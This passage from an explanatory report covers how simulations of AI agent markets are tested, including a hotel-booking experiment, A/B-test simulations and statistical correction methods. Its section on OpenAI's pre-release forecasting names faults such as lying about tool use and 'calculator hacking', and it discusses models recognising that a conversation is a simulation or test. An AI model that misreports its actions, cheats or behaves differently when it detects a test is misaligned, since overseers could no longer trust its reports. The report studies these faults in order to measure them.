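Backtests can also accidentally overstate an agent's performance. If a company announces good news in the evening and the software files it under that date, the agent may buy at that afternoon's closing price, before the news was public. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out that live tests avoid this, because future news isn't available yet, but that each trading day happens only once. Two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days, and nobody can rerun the test. Andon Labs faced the same trade-off with its radio stations.

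### A forecast with a score

The closest thing to a proper test of a forecast is OpenAI's work on chatbots. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last reply, has an unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often the new replies contain a given fault, such as lying about tool use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, then compared them with what the model did after release.

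Across these predictions and retrospective ones for earlier models, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For faults whose frequency changed substantially, the method did better than either assuming that the new model would behave like the old one or using a set of deliberately difficult test questions. GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% against 5.4%), which supports Petersson's claim that real history makes a simulation hard to recognise.

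OpenAI found that much of the error, especially in the worst cases, came from imperfect copies of the model's environment, such as web searches that return different results later. This lends some support to the argument that copying the same software makes prediction easier. But the method covers only a single reply to a user whose earlier messages are already known. In a market, each reply changes what the other agents do next, and sellers adjust to whatever works.

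We found no forecast of an agent market that had been scored against real results. Stripe's total for orders placed by agents can't be used to test a forecast, because it doesn't show which offers the agents saw, which they rejected or how prices were set. DX Research Group was better placed than most to attempt a forecast, since it had a play-money market, pre-launch tests and a live market with a record of every decision. It used the play-money market and the tests to improve the design of the live market, but neither of its papers reports a prediction of what the agents would earn.

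## How can a simulation be tested before anyone relies on it?

No scored forecast of an agent market is available, so anyone deciding whether to trust a simulation has to rely on other tests. Many researchers have relied on weak ones. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Subjective evidence, such as a rater's opinion that the agents seemed believable or a loose resemblance to a known social pattern, was the main support in 22 of the studies and the only support in 15. Most of the studies used a single run. The review covers work found by March 2025, so current practice may be better, and one person did all the classifying, so another reader might have classified some studies differently.

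Believable behaviour is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because language models are best at producing plausible text. A simulated shopkeeper can give a convincing reason for raising a price when no real shopkeeper would raise it. Untrained raters struggle to tell a model's writing from a person's, although statistical comparisons find clear differences. The models' replies tend to be longer, politer and more articulate. Some studies used a language model as the rater, and it may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

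Larooij and Törnberg ask instead for operational validity, meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. To learn how a ranking algorithm affects what people share online, researchers should compare simulated sharing with real sharing, and the style of the posts hardly matters. In a simulated market, they should check who trades and at what price, even if the agents' bargaining sounds natural.

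### A hotel market that seemed to improve

Peiying Zhu and Sidi Chang tested their own simulation much more thoroughly than this, and most of their original result disappeared. *When Guardrails Look Effective*, from September 2026, describes a simulated market for hotel rooms in which one copy of a language model acts for the guest and another for the hotel. Each guest has hidden values for extras such as breakfast, a quiet room or late checkout. The hotel's agent asks questions for two rounds and then makes an offer.

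Zhu and Chang tested two marketplace rules. One blocks questions and answers about the guest's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other stops the hotel from forcing non-essential extras into the basic package, so that guests can decline them. When both rules applied, average welfare rose with all three model sizes.

However, the rules weren't the only difference. Without them, the hotel had to offer a single package at a single price, and the guest could only accept or reject it. With them, the hotel filled in a longer form with a basic package and optional extras, and the code picked the best combination for the guest. Zhu and Chang then reran the market with the longer form and the same choice procedure for everyone:

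| Model size (billions of parameters) | Welfare gain, different forms | Welfare gain, same form | 95% interval, same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to +23.8 |
| 3 | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to +56.6 |

Most of the gain with the smallest model therefore came from the form and the choice procedure. With the middle model, the gain became a loss. A platform could reasonably introduce the longer form and the rules together, but it would then have to attribute the result to the whole package.

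### Do the accounts add up?

The simplest test is whether the simulation's totals are consistent. In the hotel market:

guest's gain = value of the room and extras − price − value of the guest's alternative

hotel's profit = price − cost

welfare = value − cost − value of the alternative

The price cancels out of the last line. Suppose a guest values a room at $200 and their alternative at $30, and the room costs the hotel $120. At a price of $170, the guest gains nothing and the hotel earns $50. At $150, the guest gains $20 and the hotel earns $30. Welfare is $50 either way. Welfare changes only if the set of bookings or the package changes. For example, adding a breakfast that costs the hotel $12 and is worth $5 to the guest lowers welfare by $7.

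These accounts reveal money that has no source and keep researchers from presenting a transfer between the two sides as a gain for the whole market. They can't show that the agents behave realistically. The code for the simulated town in Pokhara tracked every rupee, but it is still unclear whether the town's steady wages reveal anything about language models.

### Does a profit-seeking seller seek profit?

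A manipulation check tests whether an instruction to an agent has the intended effect. Zhu and Chang compared their standard prompt, which told the hotel's agent to be self-interested, with one that stressed compliance and one that put more pressure on the agent to make a profit. If the agent responds to its incentives, profit should rise from the compliance prompt to the standard prompt, and rise again under the added pressure.

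Average profit was 25.8 with the compliance prompt, 57.5 with the standard prompt and 33.8 with the extra pressure. Under pressure, the agent asked about five times as many questions to find out what it could extract from the guest, but it didn't use the answers to earn more. Zhu and Chang used only three guests and two conversations per guest for each prompt, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, they had not shown that their market contained a profit-seeking hotel, which they needed to do before drawing conclusions about rules that restrain one.

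GPT-4 passed a check of this kind when Fish and colleagues made it the only seller in their market. But passing doesn't show that an agent responds to incentives as strongly as a person would. In a simulation of deployed agents, a failure may be a useful finding about the product. If the real hotel agent also earns less when its owner demands more, the simulation should reproduce that, but the researcher should stop describing the agent as a profit maximiser.

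### Sellers whose behaviour is known

A simulation can also miss an effect because its measurements can't detect it. To rule this out, Zhu and Chang replaced the hotel's language model with two simple programs, whose behaviour they knew exactly, and applied both rules to each:

| Scripted hotel | Change in guests' gain | Change in hotel's profit | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the most profitable offer | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
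| Forces in extras that cost more than they are worth | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The rules raised welfare only with the wasteful hotel. The profit-maximising hotel charges the guest the most they would pay, so it earns most by offering the combination that creates the most value, which leaves no waste for the rules to remove. Guests gain the same amount in both cases, so someone who looked only at guests would have recommended the rules for both hotels.

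The scripted hotels show that the simulation can detect an improvement when there is one. They also show that one would need to know whether real hotels push extras that guests value at less than their cost, which no simulation of this kind can establish.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a simulated stock market. Traders that followed rules from the financial literature matched theory on all four behavioural influences studied, so if language-model traders fail the same test, the test is less likely to be at fault. Gode and Sunder's random traders are the opposite kind of control, showing how well a market works when no trader is trying to make a profit.

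### Comparing with people and with simple rules

A theoretical benchmark, such as the largest possible gains from trade, shows how far a market falls short. It is useful for judging trading software, but people often fall short of it, so meeting it can be a sign that a simulation of people is unrealistic. Human data are a better benchmark for such a simulation, as long as they include cases where nothing happened.

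*This human study did not involve human subjects* reports on a comparison by Cui and colleagues, covering 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. If someone simulated 100 effects of each kind, those rates would yield 81 correct detections and 83 false alarms, so a positive result would be no evidence that people show the effect. Simulations are probably more informative than this, because the two maximums may come from different models and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects. A benchmark made up only of famous positive findings could not have measured the rate of false alarms.

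A simulation with a small average error can also be far off on the comparison that matters. If it has equal numbers of rich and poor buyers, and sets rich buyers' offers $1 too high and poor buyers' offers $1 too low, the average offer is right but the difference between the groups is off by $2. The same paper cites a demonstration in which predicted answers that were 90% accurate led to an estimate with a bias of about 30%.

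Companies can test a simulation against records of their past experiments. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), who both work for Amazon, used 67 comparisons from a large online shop. In each comparison, the shop had randomly shown customers one of two versions of a marketing message and recorded how many clicked. Hut and Masoero simulated 1,000 of those customers per comparison and showed each simulated customer both versions.

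The simulation predicted the right direction in 70% of cases, but Hut and Masoero conclude that this isn't clear evidence that it can predict direction. It tended to predict improvements, and most of the recorded effects were improvements, so it would often have been right without knowing anything about the particular message. Always predicting that the new version would do better would have been right in 57% of cases. When Hut and Masoero sorted the results into launch, don't launch and unclear, the simulation matched the real decision 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Still, 70% seems about as good as possible, because many of the real effects were so small that a rerun of the real experiment would have agreed with the original in only 69% of cases.

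The simulated effects were also far too large. For 16 of the comparisons, Hut and Masoero simulated a period before the experiment, for which they already knew what each customer had done, and used the errors to correct the later forecasts. This reduced the squared error about 77-fold, but most of the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error. Shrinking every forecast also doesn't help a shop much in deciding which message is better.

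For a marketplace that already has users, *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* suggests checking whether a simulation ranks AI systems in the same order as their download counts or market shares do. Agreement would be encouraging, but real systems may also be popular because of price or their maker's reputation, which the simulation may leave out.

### Repeating the run

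Zhu and Chang picked the four guests for whom the rules had helped most with the largest model, and simulated each of them three more times with and without the rules:

| Guest | Welfare gain in the original run | Average gain in three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | +251 | +83.7 |
| B | +191 | −68.3 |
| C | +270 | 0 |
| D | +204 | +135 |
| Average | +229 | +37.6 |

Some decline was likely because the guests with the largest gains tend to be also lucky, an effect called the winner's curse. The new average has a 95% interval from −34.2 to +109.3, so even its sign is uncertain. Zhu and Chang kept the model's randomness low with a temperature of 0.2, but about half of the variation in this small test still came from differences between repeated runs.

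Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they don't add new guests. Suppose the true gain differs between guests with a standard deviation of 60, and repeated runs for the same guest differ with a standard deviation of 48. With 30 guests and ten runs each, the standard error of the average gain is:

√((60² + 48²/10) / 30) = 11.3

A researcher who treated the 300 results as 300 different guests would get 4.4, and might report a gain of 15 as clearly real when it could easily be chance. Averaging each guest's runs before comparing guests avoids this error. In a market where agents influence one another, different guests aren't independent either, so getting another independent result requires running the whole market again.

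Cost is one reason why researchers skip this. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs, or $5,000 and $100,000 respectively. (They give the second total as half a million dollars, which appears to be a slip.)

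### Four conditions and three verdicts

Zhu and Chang turned their checks into four conditions that a simulation should meet before anyone uses it to judge a market rule:

| Condition | What it requires | Result in the hotel market |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive validity | The agents respond to the goals in their prompts | Unresolved, because more pressure didn't lead to more profit |
| Protocol isolation | Only the rule under study differs between the groups | Failed at first, passed once everyone used the same form |
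| Stochastic stability | The effect is larger than the noise between runs | Unresolved |
| Accounting completeness | The researchers report completed sales, both sides' gains and welfare together | Passed |

Checking a simulation against the four conditions leads to one of three verdicts. If it meets all four, the researcher may draw a conclusion about the rule, including that it makes practically no difference. The result is "invalid" if a known flaw rules out the intended interpretation, and "inconclusive" if the question is sound but the evidence is too weak. The original hotel result is invalid and the corrected one is inconclusive, so neither shows that the marketplace rules don't work.

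The models are a serious limitation. Zhu and Chang used compressed versions of three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024. The same model always played both sides. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how current agents would book hotels, although the checks would work just as well with newer models. Many of the invented guests were also easy to please, since 43 of the 60 in the full set had an alternative that was worse than nothing. Both authors work for Blossom AI, but this is less of a concern than usual because they were casting doubt on their own positive result.

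The four conditions are only a minimum. None of them requires evidence from a real market, so a simulation could meet all four and still make a wrong prediction.

### Results the model can't have read

A model may match a human benchmark because its training data included the published results. The strongest protection is to test it on results released after its cutoff, the date its training data end. Developers of the largest models usually publish this date but not the data, so outsiders can rarely check for memorisation directly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that only one of 53 studies comparing language models with people had tested predictions on new scenarios. Rewording a well-known question, as Horton and colleagues did with the snow shovels, is a weaker test because the training data may still have included the general finding.

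In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their studies. Vivalt then compared the models' forecasts on 1,459 questions from 36 papers with results that came out after the models' training cutoffs, and concludes that the models can forecast the size of effects with small errors across many kinds of intervention.

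How much a small error means depends on how well other methods do. Predicting each paper's effects from the average in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 standard deviations, because most effects in economics are modest. The models also forecast each result directly, without simulating the participants. Their success suggests that a simulated market should have to beat this kind of direct forecast too.

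When no new results are available, researchers can define a large set of possible scenarios and test a random sample, as Manning and Horton did with their invented games. This works even if the model has memorised a few of the scenarios. Researchers could do the same with markets that differ in their rules and numbers of traders, but each test would need a group of people or a real market instead of a single player.

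When the simulated agent is a copy of the deployed one, memory gives it no unfair advantage, because both know the same things. The remaining risk is that the copy could recognise a famous experiment and realise it is in a simulation.

Researchers can also guard against bias from their own choices by waiting for a new model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for choosing the model, then running the decisive test on a model that didn't exist at registration. This works because a prompt that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails with another.

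Such a test is particularly useful for agent markets, since firms will move their agents to new models anyway. Passing it shows that a result wasn't tailored to one model, but the result could still be wrong about people or a real market, because the old and new models may share the same error.

### Forecasts registered in advance

The most demanding test is to record a forecast before anyone knows the outcome and then score it. For example, in OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) registered three hypotheses in advance. One was that their simulated conversations would predict the frequency of faults in GPT-5.4 better than assuming no change from the previous model.

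The results did not support that hypothesis. The simulation beat the "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better. It did better on the faults whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the forecast for 8 of those 11. Across several releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly in 84% of cases. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's deliberately difficult test questions, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the questions.

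The largest error involved a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is a good reason to start simulations from copies of live businesses, as Andon Labs does.

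Williams and colleagues fixed their final predictions before looking at the outcomes, but those predictions included a change they made to the method after GPT-5.4's release. This is legitimate as long as nobody had seen the results by then, though outsiders have to trust the company on that point. They wouldn't have to if the team had deposited its forecast outside the company before the launch.

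Williams and colleagues judge their forecasts by whether the forecasts missed any important new kind of fault, whether they got the direction of change right, and how close the predicted rates were. Someone forecasting a market could use the same three criteria. If a platform's simulation predicts that shorter search results will raise completed orders by 8%, and orders then rise by 3%, the forecast got the direction right but was off by 5 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been off by only 3. If sellers also responded to the shorter results by posting many duplicate listings, which the simulation hadn't included, that might matter more than the error in predicted orders.

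One correct prediction would prove little, since a coin toss gets the direction right half the time. A method that predicted the direction correctly in nine of ten independent market changes would be much more convincing, because chance alone would do at least that well about 1% of the time.

### Correcting a simulation with real trades

Once a market has some real trades, researchers can use them to correct a simulation as well as to test it. One way to do so is prediction-powered inference:

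estimate = simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) over a real sample

Suppose a simulation of many thousands of trades gives a mean price of $20. A researcher observes 100 real trades, simulates those same trades, and finds that the real prices are $3 lower on average. The corrected estimate is $17. If the differences between the real and simulated prices have a standard deviation of $10, the standard error of the correction is $10 / √100 = $1, so the true mean probably lies between about $15 and $19.

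*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the logic to survey statistics, where researchers have long combined a small, carefully chosen sample with predictions for the rest of the population. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction removes the simulation's bias because the simulated mean for the sample and the simulated mean for the whole market estimate the same quantity. If the simulation sets prices $3 too high on average, it should do so in both, and the error cancels.

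The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts individual trades. If real prices have a standard deviation of $12, the 100 real trades alone would give a standard error of $1.20, so the simulation reduces it by only 20 cents. If the gaps varied more than the prices, this simple version would be less precise than the real trades alone. A refined version avoids that by giving a poor simulation less weight.

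Adding simulated responses to human data has so far produced only modest gains in precision. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined estimate was about as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, so the simulated decisions reduced the standard error by only about 6%.

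The method also requires the real sample to represent the population of interest. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tests samples that don't, such as those with too many men or too many conservatives. Adding the simulated correction brought the estimate closer to the result for the full human sample in only 40.7% of draws, so it usually made the estimate worse.

A market that doesn't exist yet has no trades to sample. A researcher might take the correction from an existing market, but that assumes the simulation's error is the same in both. Suppose the $3 gap comes from a shop with human customers, and the simulation is meant to predict prices after agents take over the buying. If the true mean price then turns out to be $22, the uncorrected forecast of $20 is off by $2 and the "corrected" forecast of $17 is off by $5. The standard error would still be $1,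 because it measures only the uncertainty from a small sample of the old market. Fitting a simulation by the method of simulated moments has the same weakness.

Even after the launch, 100 trades from one market aren't independent in the way that answers from 100 separate survey respondents are. If the market is in a bubble, all the trades may be at inflated prices, and collecting more won't show what would have happened without the bubble. The usual standard error formula assumes independent observations, so it would greatly understate the uncertainty. Data from many separate markets would solve this, but few companies run more than one.

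### Which tests does a claim need?

The four kinds of claim set out at the beginning, from "this can happen" to "the effect will be this large", need increasingly strong tests:

| Claim | Tests it needs |
|---|---|
| Something can happen | Accounts that add up, and a full record of the case |
| Why it happens | Manipulation checks, scripted agents, and repeated runs in which only the suspected cause differs |
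| Which way an outcome moves | The same checks with several prompts and models, and success at predicting the direction of known changes in similar markets |
| How large the effect will be | A representative sample of real trades from the same market, or a good record of scored forecasts for similar ones |

Ye and colleagues, whose TRAILS checklist covers changes to the prompt, model and set-up, would expect even an exploratory result to hold across more than one prompt, run or model. That is sensible for a claim about people or agents in general. But if a firm tests an exact copy of its own shopping agent and the copy sends all its money to a fraudulent seller, that single run is important evidence about the firm's agent, even if no other model would do the same.

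The hotel market supports a claim of the first kind because it shows that the effect of changing the offer form and choice procedure can look like the benefit of a rule. With the form held constant, it doesn't yet support any claim about whether the rules help or harm guests and hotels together. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) is similarly cautious, making claims about patterns and avoiding exact estimates. In its simulation, language models make decisions about investment, regulation and funding while fixed rules run the market.

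Forecasts of how large an effect will be are the hardest to test in advance. Before a market opens, a researcher can check the simulation's accounts, incentives, measurements and noise, and can show that a forecast holds across several models, but these checks don't measure how far the simulated numbers are from the real ones. A platform that needs a numerical estimate could first open the market to a small, randomly chosen group of customers, though a pilot with few agents may not show what happens when most customers use agents.
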